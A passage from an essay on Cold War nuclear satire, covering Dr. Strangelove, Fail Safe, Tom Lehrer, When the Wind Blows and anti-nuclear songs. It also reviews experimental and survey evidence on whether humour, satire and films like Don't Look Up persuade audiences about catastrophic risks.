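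The jokes about "gaps" mock the arms race by showing each side wanting whatever the other has, without asking whether a second one would be any use. The Soviet ambassador says his government built the doomsday machine partly because it was cheaper than competing in everything else, and partly because it heard that the Americans were working on one and feared a "doomsday gap". At the end, as the survivors plan to live underground, the American general Buck Turgidson warns of a "mineshaft gap".

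American politicians worried about a "missile gap" in the years before the film. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, describes a 1960 Air Force briefing that predicted 125 long-range Soviet missiles by 1961 and 490 by 1963. The actual numbers were 16 and 122, and the United States was well ahead.

The war starts because Plan R lets a lower commander retaliate if a surprise attack has destroyed Washington. General Jack D. Ripper, who believes that fluoride in drinking water is a communist plot, uses the plan to order an attack on his own. The president approved it after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility. A radio device on the bombers also blocks false orders from the enemy. Lindley points out that each measure seems sensible alone, but together they make a madman's order almost impossible to reverse. When the president asks what happened to the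 tests meant to keep such men out of command, Turgidson says he thinks it unfair to condemn the whole programme for "a single slip up". The Eisenhower administration really had given some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and Burr calls this one of the most sensitive secrets of the Cold War.

Turgidson's best-known speech is almost a direct quotation from Kahn's book. He asks the president to choose between two "regrettable, but nevertheless, distinguishable" postwar worlds, one with 20 million dead and the other with 150 million. The book has a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". The arithmetic is correct, and George C. Scott gets the laugh by delivering it with a salesman's enthusiasm.

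The bomb hardly matters in *Dr. Strangelove* until the last few minutes. Contingent Magazine's *Hotline Suspense* traces nearly every turn of the plot to a telephone call. A British officer works out the code that would recall the bombers but lacks the change for a pay phone, and an American colonel hesitates to shoot open a Coca-Cola machine for coins because it is private property. Robert Brustein, reviewing the film in The New York Review of Books in February 1964, thought the film's only politics was "outrage against the malevolence of officialdom".

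### The same story told straight

Later in 1964 Sidney Lumet released *Fail Safe*, based on a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that resembled *Red Alert* closely enough to provoke a plagiarism lawsuit. Henry Fonda plays the president as a thoughtful and decent man who cannot stop the bombers that a technical fault has sent to Moscow. He has New York destroyed to convince the Soviets that the attack was an accident and prevent a wider war.

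Maland thinks the difference in tone changes the political meaning. In *Fail Safe* responsible leaders deal with a tragic malfunction, so a viewer can grieve for New York and still trust the people in charge. In *Dr. Strangelove* the bomber crew handle their equipment superbly, and the fault lies in the plans and the men who made them. The critic Andrew Sarris thought this film could reassure viewers too. If monstrous hypocrites run the Pentagon, he wrote, viewers can assume that more reasonable chiefs would avert the disaster. His objection is fair for the scenes with Ripper, who is insane, but weaker for Plan R, which reasonable people approved.

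Burdick and Wheeler presented their story as something that could really happen, so experts could argue with it. The philosopher Sidney Hook wrote, by Brustein's count, some eighty pages refuting the novel. In a letter to the same magazine, Hook (1964) said the evidence showed that the novel had had a "terrific impact on its readers". Brustein replied that nobody but Hook had taken its claims seriously. Kubrick offered his film as a joke, which made it harder to refute but easier to dismiss. According to an article on the Marxists Internet Archive, audiences in 1964 could laugh it off as a comic book because nearly everything about the bomb was secret and they had almost no way of knowing how accurate the film was.

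Boyer, in the Arms Control Association's *"Dr. Strangelove" at 40*, judges that Lumet's *Fail Safe* "did not capture the public imagination" and that Kubrick's comedy became the classic. This is weak evidence that comedy works better than drama, because Kubrick's film came out first and many people had already seen the plot treated as comedy by the time *Fail Safe* was released.

### Did the film change how the Air Force controlled its weapons?

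A writer for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, credits *Dr. Strangelove* with inspiring changes in how the Air Force handled nuclear weapons, citing the coded switches the Air Force was using by the 1970s. Most of the dates count against this. Coded locks, which stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon, date back to President Kennedy's June 1962 order for American weapons in Europe, more than a year and a half before the film opened. Mason says that most other American weapons received locks later in the 1960s and submarine missiles only in the late 1990s. The film could have hurried some of those later decisions, but their timing alone does not show that it did.

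The Air Force was already using "positive control" in 1958. Under this system, bombers on alert turned back unless they received a definite order to attack. Airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air that makes Ripper's attack possible, continued after the film. It ended after B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Boyer cites the historian Fred Kaplan's view that a commander could have launched an attack like Ripper's under the procedures in force from 1961 to 1968. If Kaplan is right, such an attack remained possible for four years after Kubrick's film came out.

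The fiction seems to have worried the Air Force about its image. In 1963 and 1964 the service made a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to show that no rogue officer could start a war. Burr infers that it was a response to the fiction because work on it seems to have begun around June 1963, a year after the novel *Fail-Safe* and two months after the *New York Times* had described Kubrick's plot. He found no sign that the Air Force ever showed the documentary. He suspects that a film advertising America's readiness for nuclear war did not suit President Johnson, who wanted calmer relations with Moscow.

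### Tom Lehrer and the survival advice

Tom Lehrer, a mathematics teacher who sang satirical songs at the piano, made similar jokes before Kubrick. "We Will All Go Together When We Go", which Boyer dates to 1958, begins with the sadness of an ordinary funeral and presents nuclear war as the solution, since nobody will be left to mourn if everybody dies at once. As with the doomsday machine, the steps seem reasonable but lead to a monstrous conclusion. Lehrer sets this to a rousing tune that invites the audience to join in.

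Lehrer wrote more nuclear songs in the mid-1960s. "Who's Next?" lists the countries acquiring the bomb and ends in the segregated American South with the line "We'll try to stay serene and calm, when Alabama gets the bomb", which Melanie McDonagh quotes in the *Spectator*. In "Wernher von Braun", the German engineer who built rockets for Hitler and then for the United States says that where they come down is not his department. Lehrer liked a newspaper's remark that his enemy was "not evil, but benign stupidity" (Wald, 1997, *Tom Lehrer interview, 1997*).

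Official and journalistic advice on surviving a nuclear war gave satirists plenty of material. In September 1961 *Life* magazine told Americans that 97 out of 100 people could be saved from fallout, and recommended hot tea or baking soda for radiation sickness. *U.S. News & World Report* reassured readers that they could still write cheques on a bank that the bombs had destroyed. A RAND study that August had estimated that a large attack on American cities would kill 80% of the population. Maland thinks Kubrick may have been answering such articles in the scene where the bomber's pilot reads out the contents of the crew's survival kits, which include chewing gum, nylon stockings and a combined Bible and Russian phrase book. Strangelove's final proposal is also a civil defence plan, in which the country's leaders would shelter in mineshafts with ten women to each man.

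This kind of satire returned when fear of nuclear war rose again in the early 1980s. In *The Atomic Cafe* (1982), Jayne Loader, Kevin Rafferty and Pierce Rafferty edited together newsreels, army training films and civil defence films, including one in which a cartoon turtle teaches children to duck and cover. The film has no narrator. Audiences laughed at what officials had seriously told the public thirty years earlier, while some of Reagan's officials were again saying that people could survive a nuclear war.

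Raymond Briggs drew on British civil defence advice in his 1982 picture-strip book *When the Wind Blows*, which became an animated film in 1986. Jim Bloggs, a retired man, brings home government leaflets from the public library and builds the shelter they recommend by leaning doors against a wall, while his wife Hilda worries about the state of the house. They survive the explosion and then sicken from radiation, still certain that the authorities will come to help. Briggs makes it harder than *The Atomic Cafe* does to feel cleverer than the people portrayed, because his couple are kind, they do exactly what the government told them to do, and the jokes run out as the couple get sicker.

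### Facing the danger or making peace with it

Kubrick believed that people had stopped facing the danger. *Then and Now* (Shafizadeh, 2015) quotes notes in which he wrote that full stomachs, television and comfortable homes had pacified them, and that "We deny the threat." On this view, satire weakens denial. Somebody who would avoid a lecture on nuclear war will buy a ticket to a comedy and, having laughed at the generals, may find it harder to believe that they have the danger under control. Boyer had listed that confidence in experts among the reasons Americans stopped worrying after 1963. The historian Lewis Mumford made the largest claim for the film, calling it "the first break in the catatonic cold war trance" in a letter to the *New York Times* in March 1964. Kubrick was more modest, saying that year that laughter could "only make people a little more thoughtful", according to the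 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Stanley Kubrick's doomsday machine and 'Dr. Stangelove'*.

Other critics thought the laughter made nuclear war easier to live with. In *Theater, Etc* (1964), Susan Sontag called *Dr. Strangelove* "a very cheerful film" and "nihilism for the masses", and found its ending, in which mushroom clouds rise to the wartime song "We'll Meet Again", curiously reassuring. Brustein loved the film and described a similar effect, "a temporary purgation" of fear. He valued the release of feelings of impotence that were "consuming us all". But people who feel better about being powerless have no more reason to join a campaign than before, so on this point his praise supports Sontag's complaint.

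In *Doctor Kubrick*, a student newspaper review, Rosenbaum (1964) objected to treating the film as "audience therapy". He argued that viewers are still laughing at the end only because Kubrick has convinced them that no other reaction is possible. This answers the charge that the film is cheerful, but not the charge that it encourages resignation, since people who think they can only laugh have given up. Rosenbaum accepted that the film contains no alternative to the madness, and said he had no answer to that criticism. Kubrick said in interviews that people needed "a concrete alternative to the present balance of terror", but he did not put one in the film.

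Peace campaigners also disagreed about *Dr. Strangelove*. Deutsch (2016), in *'No communist could dream of a more effective anti-American film'*, remembers his mother, a dedicated activist, coming home from the cinema in tears because people had laughed. A writer in *Sanity*, the magazine of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, defended the film as more than parody and called its American characters "very real people" (AM, *Gentlemen, You Can't Fight In Here! This is the War Room*).

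If satire weakens denial, we would expect people to leave the cinema more willing to talk about the danger and perhaps to act on it. If it produces resignation, they would think the danger just as great, but feel less troubled by it and do nothing. Viewers could also have had both reactions, one after the other.

Lehrer doubted that satire had much effect. In *Tom Lehrer*, a 2000 interview with The A.V. Club, he said it was not even preaching to the converted but "titillating the converted". He liked to quote the comedian Peter Cook's sarcastic tribute to the satirical cabarets of 1930s Berlin, which Cook said had done so much to stop Hitler. Lehrer said his own concerts attracted only people who already agreed with him. He did allow that people might reconsider a subject they had thought untouchable after hearing a roomful of people laugh at it. Listeners had also told him that "The Vatican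 Rag", his song about the Catholic Church, had shown them that they were not alone. A song can reassure people in this way without changing their opinions.

### The audience for Dr. Strangelove

The box-office figures suggest that Kubrick also drew much of his audience from people already receptive to his satire. Maland reports that the film set house records at one New York cinema and did strong business in the city for at least nine weeks, but slowed in smaller places and finished 14th among the films of 1964. Sontag noticed sixteen-year-olds queuing to see it. Ticket sales reflect how many people were curious about the film, but not what they thought afterwards.

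The surviving letters about *Dr. Strangelove* are mostly from people with strong feelings. Stars and Letters (2024) describes one in which a Mrs Dobbs of Florida told Kubrick in June 1964 that the film was "despicable" and warned other Americans not to see it. A *Washington Post* reporter thought that showing the film abroad might harm the United States as much as "many a coup or revolution". Deutsch found that communist reviewers in Europe mostly admired it, but he found no public showing in any Warsaw Pact country in the 1960s or 1970s, so it could not have had the feared effect on audiences there.

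Later writers have made bolder claims about *Dr. Strangelove*. The *Bulletin* says that the film helped millions of viewers confront their fears and influenced the 1964 presidential election, in which Johnson attacked Barry Goldwater's remarks about using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Its only evidence of influence on the election is that the film was in cinemas during the campaign, and Johnson's advertisements are a more direct explanation. Booker Horror's *Dr. Strangelove* dates the end of the peak of nuclear terror in American culture to 1964, partly because of the film, but worry had begun to fade before the film opened.

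Nobody appears to have surveyed audiences before and after they saw *Dr. Strangelove*, or polled people who had seen it and people who hadn't to compare their views. Sontag, Brustein and Mumford were describing their own reactions and guessing at other people's.

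## Experiments on whether humour persuades people about serious risks

Since *Dr. Strangelove* came out, researchers have run many experiments on shorter comic messages. They usually assign people at random to a funny message, a serious one or something unrelated, and then ask everybody the same questions. Random assignment avoids the main difficulty with the surveys on *The Day After*, whose viewers chose to watch. But the participants are often students who read or watch something for a few minutes because a researcher asked them to, which is quite different from going to the cinema.

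### How a joke affects an argument

Humour is good at getting attention. Skalski (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Eisend, which combined the results of many earlier studies and found that humour in advertising raised both attention and good feeling. An earlier review by Weinberger and Gulas concluded that funny messages almost always attract attention and generally do not harm comprehension. Campaigners therefore have little reason to worry that the audience will misunderstand a funny message, and more reason to worry that people will understand it but ignore it.

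In one of two experiments that Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne published in 2007, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by Bill Maher, an American political comedian. Students who found the monologue funnier also liked Maher more, read more closely and thought of fewer objections. But they were also more likely to discount the message as only a joke that need not change their minds.

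Humour can have opposing effects on persuasion. People who hear an unwelcome claim about nuclear weapons in a speech usually start listing objections. When they hear the same claim from a comedian, they are busy following the joke and may not bother to argue. But they can also conclude that the routine was clever, that comedians exaggerate, and that nothing in it called for a change of mind.

The Maher study could not show that the humour caused any of this, since students who already agreed with him may have found him funnier. In the other experiment, researchers made funny and serious versions of material by the comedian Chris Rock and told only some readers that it came from a comedian. Each of 204 undergraduates read one of the four versions. Students discounted the funny versions more than the serious ones, although they thought about both equally hard. The funny versions were no more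 persuasive immediately afterwards, but a week later they showed a sleeper effect, a persuasive effect that appears or grows some time after the message.

Psychologists who tested American army films during the Second World War named the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people store an argument separately from their reason for ignoring it, and forget the reason sooner. A student might at first remember Rock's point together with the thought that he was only being funny, but later remember the point alone and find it more convincing. If comedies about nuclear war work like this, a survey taken the same night would miss most of their effect.

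### Average effects across many studies

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of these ideas and combines 89 studies from several fields. It measures humour's effect as a correlation, where 0 means humour made no difference and 1 would mean it explained everything. The overall correlation was .13, which Walter and colleagues call weak. The table also converts their results for each outcome into percentages, assuming that the funny-message group and the comparison group were the same size and that scores followed a bell curve.

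| What the studies measured | Average correlation | Share scoring above the overall midpoint, funny message against comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | .23 | 59% against 41% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 55% against 45% |
| Intentions to act | .09 | 54% against 46% |

So humour helps people learn something, changes their opinions a little and changes what they plan to do slightly less. Small effects are normal in persuasion research and can still matter when the audience is very large. But intentions are easier to change than behaviour, as the reactions to *The Day After* suggested, so humour probably changes what people do even less.

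Walter and colleagues found no support for the sleeper effect. Their result deserves more weight than the Chris Rock experiment, which compared about a hundred readers of funny versions with about a hundred readers of serious ones. Reliably detecting an average-sized effect on attitudes would take about 270 people in each group, so a study as small as the Rock experiment would miss such an effect more often than not, and a positive result from it could easily be luck. Nobody can rule out much slower influence, such as *On the Beach*'s effect on Helen Caldicott, but the experiments give no reason to expect discounted jokes to generally persuade people later.

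In these studies, adding humour made a message more persuasive up to a point, then less persuasive. Jokes related to the subject of the message also worked better on people who were already highly involved with it. The best jokes in *Dr. Strangelove* are related to its subject, because the doomsday machine is funny only to someone who follows the logic of deterrence. This suggests the film was more persuasive to people who already thought about nuclear strategy than to teenagers who had come to see Peter Sellers, though the studies tested much shorter messages.

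Satirical news programmes are closer to Kubrick's film than comic advertisements are, because they mock people in power. Burgers and Brugman (2022), in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, combined experiments with 22,969 participants in total, comparing satire with ordinary news carrying similar information and with messages carrying no relevant information. People learned more from satire than from the irrelevant messages, but no more than from ordinary news. Compared with ordinary news, satire left people in a better mood and more inclined to discount what they had heard. The experiments gave only limited evidence that satire persuaded people.

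On these figures, a comedy has an advantage over a good news report mainly among people who would not have watched the report. Satire was also more persuasive on television than online or in print, and more persuasive when it targeted people or groups. A film may therefore lower the public's opinion of generals more easily than it changes their views on deterrence.

*More engagement equals more persuasion?* (2025) reports that individual experiments on satirical news have found large effects, small effects and none. Part of the reason may be that enjoyment affects attitudes in more than one way. In a laboratory experiment in *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* (2022), participants watched either three satirical or three regular news videos about the same topics. Satire changed their positive emotions, which moved attitudes both towards the satirist's point and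 away from it. These effects offset each other, so the satire seemed to have no overall effect on attitudes.

The experiments also have a common design weakness. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared a funny item with an unfunny one. A comedy clip and a news clip differ in presenter, pace and tone as well as jokes, so any of these could explain a difference in results. The Rock experiment was better in this respect because the researchers varied how funny the same material was.

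### Fear against humour in climate messages

An experiment on climate change more directly compares the frightening approach of *The Day After* with the humorous approach of *Dr. Strangelove*. In *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or purely informative video about climate change, or an unrelated control video. Both the frightening and the funny video made people more willing to take part in climate activism than the control did, but only the frightening video directly raised their perception of the risk.

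This result seemed useful to campaigners because it suggested that a joke could get people to act without first making them more afraid. But most of the same researchers then registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment with the same videos and questions and a similar sample. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) reports that neither the effect of fear nor the effect of humour on the whole group appeared again.

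Only the age result held in the replication. In both experiments, the funny video raised perceived risk only among the youngest adults, who in the replication were aged from 18 to just under 22. The researchers suggest that persuasion is hard to study when public debate is changing quickly. Young people may have become so used to hearing about climate change that one more short video made no difference. The first results may also have been partly due to chance, and a campaign should not rely on them.

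### *Don't Look Up*

Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021) is the closest modern test of satire about a global catastrophe. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth in about six months and try to persuade the American government to deflect it. Meanwhile, a technology company wants to mine the comet for minerals and a media campaign denies that it exists. The attempt to break it up for mining fails and the comet hits. As in *Dr. Strangelove*, the people in charge are fools and nearly everybody dies. McKay meant the film as an allegory of climate change, although none of the characters mention it.

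Viewers streamed *Don't Look Up* for 150 million hours in one week, according to *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* by Marshall and Lu, who work for the climate campaign group Potential Energy. The film lasts about two hours and twenty minutes, so that equals roughly 65 million complete viewings.

Supporters of *Don't Look Up* quickly credited it with more than attracting attention. *‘Don’t Look Up’ Inspires Powerful Conversations About the Climate Crisis* is Netflix's account of its own film. In an article by the German broadcaster DW, the climate scientist Michael Mann called the comedy "the spoonful of sugar that makes the medicine go down". He compared it with Charlie Chaplin's satires on fascism, which he said had changed how people saw Hitler. Peter Cook made the opposite point in his joke about the Berlin cabarets, but neither man offered a measurement of satire's effect.

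The Conversation's *Don't Look Up shows bashing people over the head with facts does not work* makes the more careful argument that people attach more importance to topics that get more media coverage, whether they love or hate the film. The evidence from *The Day After* makes this claim about salience plausible. In its review, the campaign group Climate Outreach asked the harder questions of whether the film would interest new groups, appeal across party lines and leave anybody feeling able to act. Two surveys give partial answers.

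*Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion* (Buckley, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) includes a study of the film by Melissa Merry and Rodger Payne of the University of Louisville. They surveyed American adults in April and May 2022, about four months after the film's release, and 23% had seen it. Viewers rated how absorbed they had been in the story, for instance whether they could picture themselves in it. Merry and Payne then compared viewers at each level of absorption with people who had not seen the film.

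Viewers who were highly absorbed in the film were more concerned about climate change than non-viewers, more motivated to do something, more supportive of government action and more confident that they could act. They were no more likely to think that cutting their own emissions would make a difference or that climate change could be stopped. Moderately absorbed viewers were less motivated than non-viewers and had a weaker sense of efficacy. The researchers suggest that a story has to absorb people deeply before they stop arguing with it.

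A simpler explanation is that people who already worry about the climate are probably more easily absorbed in an allegory about it. Merry and Payne call their study an experiment, but they did not assign anybody to watch the film, so some of the apparent effect of being absorbed must come from opinions viewers already held. Strong Democrats averaged 4.08 out of 5 for absorption, while weak Republicans averaged 3.37. Worry also varies within each party, so adjusting for party would not remove the problem.

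Marshall and Lu found a polarised reaction to the film in a national survey with over 2,700 responses. Support for immediate government action on climate change was 1% higher among Democrats who watched it and 9% higher among independents, but 15% lower among Republicans. They attribute these differences to the film, but the survey cannot prove this because people chose whether to watch.

Taken at face value, Marshall and Lu's figures imply that the film did slightly more harm than good to its cause. In the Louisville survey, about 46% of viewers were Democrats, 25% independents and 27% Republicans, counting those who leaned towards a party as members. If those viewers had reacted like Marshall and Lu's, the average change would be (0.46 × 1) + (0.25 × 9) − (0.27 × 15), a fall of just over one point.

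Merry and Payne came to a more hopeful conclusion about Republicans. The more absorbed Republican viewers were, the more they agreed that the government should follow climate scientists' recommendations. This compares Republican viewers with one another, while the 15% drop probably comes from comparing them with Republicans who had not watched, so both results could be true. Republican viewers were only moderately absorbed on average, and moderately absorbed viewers were the ones who ended up less motivated than non-viewers. Perhaps the story gripped a minority of Republican viewers and annoyed the rest.

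*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports a more encouraging result from a British experiment on serious climate fiction. People gave more to environmental causes after watching video stories about characters who take climate action in the present. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than stated opinions. The characters in those videos also do something useful, while the astronomers in *Don't Look Up* do everything they can and fail.

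### Sympathisers, the uninterested and opponents

People who already agree with a satirist's view can't move much further towards it. Merry and Payne found no difference between strong and weak Democrats in how absorption affected their views, which they attributed to a ceiling effect because most Democrats were already worried. Polls before *The Day After* showed a similar ceiling in support for a nuclear freeze. Comedy may still encourage sympathisers, as Lehrer's listeners told him "The Vatican Rag" had done, but a survey that asks only about opinions will not measure that encouragement.

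Uninterested people seem the most promising audience, because the main difficulty is getting their attention. The results for young adults suggest this, as does Burgers and Brugman's finding that satire persuaded students more than the general public. But not everybody in this group likes jokes about serious subjects. According to the University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026), Nick Carcioppolo and his students ran two studies that grouped people by how open they were to comic messages, and found that some groups were much easier to persuade with humour than others. A campaign that tests its jokes on its own staff may therefore learn very little about how other people will react.

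The evidence on whether humour persuades opponents is the most mixed. Burgers and Brugman found stronger persuasion among Republicans than among other voters, the reverse of Marshall and Lu's result. American satirical news leans to the left, so Democrats may already agree with most of it. In *Fighting lies with facts or humor*, Boukes and Hameleers compared satirical corrections of false claims with ordinary ones and found that both reduced belief in the claims equally. The ordinary corrections worked best on people who already agreed with them, while the satirical ones worked whether or not people agreed. But satire could also make people on each side dislike the other more, at least if they agreed with the correction.

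A correction deals with one false claim, whereas *Don't Look Up* spends over two hours mocking people who ignore scientists, and some of its viewers will recognise themselves. Little (2022), in *The use of satire to communicate science in Don't Look Up*, sees this as the risk when satirists mock people whom scientists also want to reach. Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had less of this problem because the Air Force generals it mocked made up very little of its audience.

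### Taking the satirist for an ally

Some viewers do not notice that a satire is mocking them. In 2009 Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam published an experiment on *The Colbert Report*, a television programme in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator to ridicule such commentators. Their 332 participants watched him and then described his opinions. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny, but liberals tended to say that he was being satirical, while conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

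Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach found something similar in 1974 with *All in the Family*, an American comedy series about a bigot called Archie Bunker. The writers meant to make bigotry look ridiculous, but prejudiced viewers were more likely than others to admire Archie and to think he won the arguments.

People who discount a satirist's message understand it but aren't persuaded, whereas people who misread it think the satirist agrees with them and may become more confident in their views. Satire that imitates its target is especially easy to misread, because taken literally it expresses the target's own views. For instance, a viewer who agreed with Herman Kahn could have found Turgidson's speech about acceptable losses sensible but overenthusiastic.

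Viewers can misread an allegory in another way, because they have to work out what the story is about. Merry and Payne note that some people probably took *Don't Look Up* to be about the Covid-19 pandemic. A viewer who thought officials had lied about the pandemic could see the film's dishonest president as confirmation, and feel no pressure to think about climate change.

### Reach against persuasion: an invented example

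The usual argument for a comic film is that it reaches more people. One study, summarised on Social Science Space, concluded that humorous campaigns can extend their reach because people share them. Whether the larger audience makes up for weaker persuasion depends partly on how much larger the audience is and how much weaker the persuasion is.

Suppose a serious documentary about a catastrophic risk reaches 1 million people and persuades 4% of them, while a comedy on the same subject reaches 3 million and persuades 2%. All the numbers in the table are invented.

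| Version | Audience | Persuaded | Put off | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1 million | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Comedy | 3 million | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Comedy that also puts off 1% of its audience | 3 million | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Comedy whose audience is two-thirds people who already agree | 3 million | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

In the simple case, the comedy persuades 50% more people than the documentary, and it would still persuade more people if it changed the minds of only 1.4% of its viewers. But that lead disappears if the comedy turns one viewer in 150 against the cause. It also disappears if most of the extra audience already agreed, because the 2% rate then applies only to the million viewers who didn't. Both problems would also affect the documentary, and people who already agree may well make up an even larger share of its audience.

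## Songs, screenings and the campaigns that used them

People often enjoy a song without taking in its words, so a protest song can reach millions of listeners while most of them learn very little from it. Even people who understand a song or film and agree with it may not act unless somebody gives them something to do.

"Eve of Destruction" was the most successful American record of the 1960s to mention nuclear war. P. F. Sloan wrote it at 19, Barry McGuire recorded it for Dunhill Records in July 1965, and it was number one by late September. The song is mostly about Vietnam, racial hatred in Alabama, China and idle senators, with only a few lines about the bomb, including "If the button is pushed, there's no runnin' away". In an interview for Time's *Rock ‘n’ Roll*, Sloan said the bomb was like a cloud hanging over him all the time. But he thought America had to stay in Vietnam, though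 he did not know why, and he wanted to fix a world full of hate by changing it to love.

### What listeners understood

The sociologists R. Serge Denisoff and Mark Levine asked students about "Eve of Destruction" and reported in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1971 that only a minority grasped the song's full message.

Research on other songs in the 1980s points the same way. The Los Angeles Times article *Rock music lyrics are of little consequence to him* describes a survey in which students had no idea what 37% of their 622 favourite songs were about. Lorraine Prinsky, one of the two professors who ran it, concluded that parents hear more sophisticated themes in songs than their children can understand. Leming (1987), in *Rock Music and the Socialization of Moral Values in Early Adolescence*, tested 58 academically talented children aged 11 to 15. They interpreted the same lyrics in many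 different ways and rejected any values in them that clashed with those of their community.

These studies probably understate what people get from a song. Someone who cannot explain the verses of "Eve of Destruction" to a researcher still knows from the title that the singer expects a catastrophe. But that listener has learned less than a viewer of *The Day After*, whose subject was hard to miss.

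### Radio bans and an answer record

According to The History Reader's *Folk Rock Explosion*, Dunhill sent a tape of the song to the Los Angeles station KFWB to find out whether the lyrics were too controversial to broadcast. The programme director played it immediately, and it became the station's most requested record since the Beatles' "I Want to Hold Your Hand".

Other stations had refused three earlier records on social or political subjects, among them Lena Horne's civil rights song "Now". MCRFB's *Are We On The Cusp Of ‘Destruction’?* (1965) reprints a report from the trade paper *Billboard* in which Lou Adler, who ran Dunhill, explained the change. He said that the guitar and harmonica let disc jockeys recognise the record as a commercial product, and he denied that it was a protest song. Dunhill had sold close to 200,000 copies within three weeks.

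*Time* reported that attempts at a blanket ban failed, but many stations chose not to play the song on grounds of taste. One Los Angeles disc jockey asked how the enemy would feel if such a tune were number one in America. In Britain, the BBC kept it off general entertainment programmes, but it still reached number three. The objections came mostly from people who worked in broadcasting. The manager of KRLA, the leading station in Los Angeles, told *Billboard* that there had been "surprisingly little comment" from listeners and more from his own staff, who were divided.

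Some stations that did play "Eve of Destruction" gave equal time to "The Dawn of Correction", an answer record by the Spokesmen. They sang that the West had to keep free people from "Red domination", and in one verse defended deterrence on the ground that nobody would be crazy enough to push the button. The song reached number 36. Staff Sergeant Barry Sadler did much better with "The Ballad of the Green Berets", a tribute to American soldiers, which went to number one within months of McGuire's record. The music historian Garofalo compares the charts of those years to a national referendum on the Vietnam War. They were a poor measure of opinion, since fans could buy records on both sides and had no way to vote against one.

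"Eve of Destruction" had no organisation behind it to recruit its listeners as members or marchers. Public alarm about nuclear war had already faded, and the music business was selling a milder rebellion that teenagers could join by buying a record or a pair of striped trousers. In the same article, *Time* described songs defending the right to wear long hair, and Sonny Bono's record about being asked to leave a restaurant because of his clothes.

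### The hits of the 1980s

Three anti-nuclear songs became international hits during the second alarm.

| Song | Highest place, United States | Highest place, Britain | How the singers present the superpowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nena, "99 Luftballons" (1983) | 2, in German | 1, in English | Jittery commanders start a war over some toy balloons |
| Frankie Goes to Hollywood, "Two Tribes" (1984) | 43 | 1, for nine weeks | Two tribes fight a war that neither can win |
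| Sting, "Russians" (1985) | 16 | 12 | Both sides' leaders talk nonsense, and ordinary Russians presumably love their children |

Overpeck says that all three songs dwell on how petty the superpowers' quarrel was. None of the singers takes the American or the Soviet side, which suited a campaign that was asking both countries to stop. In the video for "Two Tribes", actors made up as Reagan and the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko wrestle in a ring. The dance track also uses an actor's voice from the British government's civil defence films, *Protect and Survive*, giving official advice about what to do with the dead.

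The American success of "99 Luftballons" is an extreme case of listeners buying a song without following the words. Nena had recorded an English version, but American radio stations preferred the German one. Many buyers must have learned roughly what the song was about from disc jockeys and journalists, who explained the story.

There is very little evidence that these songs changed anybody's opinion, and no known survey measured their effect on listeners. "99 Luftballons" topped the West German chart in 1983, and in November of that year the West German parliament accepted the new American missiles. The first cruise missiles had already arrived in Britain when "Two Tribes" came out. The songs' popularity did not bring a change in policy, but that does not show they had no effect, since many West Germans opposed the missiles and the government went ahead regardless.

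### Money, crowds and shared identity

Denisoff divided protest songs into "rhetorical" ones, which are meant to change public opinion, and "magnetic" ones, which draw people into a movement and strengthen their loyalty to it. The hits were mostly rhetorical. A good example of a magnetic song is "The H-Bomb's Thunder", which the science-fiction writer John Brunner wrote for the first march to Aldermaston in 1958. It was never a hit, but singing it kept the tired marchers in step and made them feel that they belonged together.

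Music also raised money for campaigns. In 1981 Michael Eavis, a Somerset dairy farmer and supporter of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), revived the Glastonbury Festival on his farm as a benefit for CND. About 18,000 people came, the CND symbol stood on top of the main stage, and Eavis gave the campaign £20,000 from the profits. Anyone who bought a ticket to hear the bands helped pay for leaflets and coaches, whether or not they agreed with CND. A campaign can therefore gain from music without persuading anybody, and the money raised is much easier to measure than changes in opinion.

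CND grew from a few thousand national members in 1979 to around 100,000 in the mid-1980s. The growth began after NATO decided in December 1979 to station cruise missiles in Britain, well before the first CND festival, so music did little to start it. Concerts gave people who were already worried a pleasant way to meet and a place to sign up. In the United States, Bruce Springsteen, Jackson Browne and James Taylor performed at the New York rally of June 1982. Their names may have enlarged the crowd, but freeze groups across the country had been organising for two years and would have filled much of Central Park without them.

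### Organising around The Day After

American freeze groups treated ABC's film as the largest recruiting opportunity they would ever have. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War told the *New York Times*. Overpeck reconstructed their plans from the papers of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which activists called the Freeze.

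The Freeze, SANE and Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group, began planning together in the summer of 1983. Activists obtained copies of the film well before the broadcast, so they could prepare people for it. The Freeze wrote a manual for members who might have to speak on local radio, which summarised the plot, explained the scientific references and advised them to write down "good quotes" beforehand. Conservative groups complained that they had no copies. The president of the American Security Council, which supported deterrence, took their lack of copies as proof that the producers favoured the other side.

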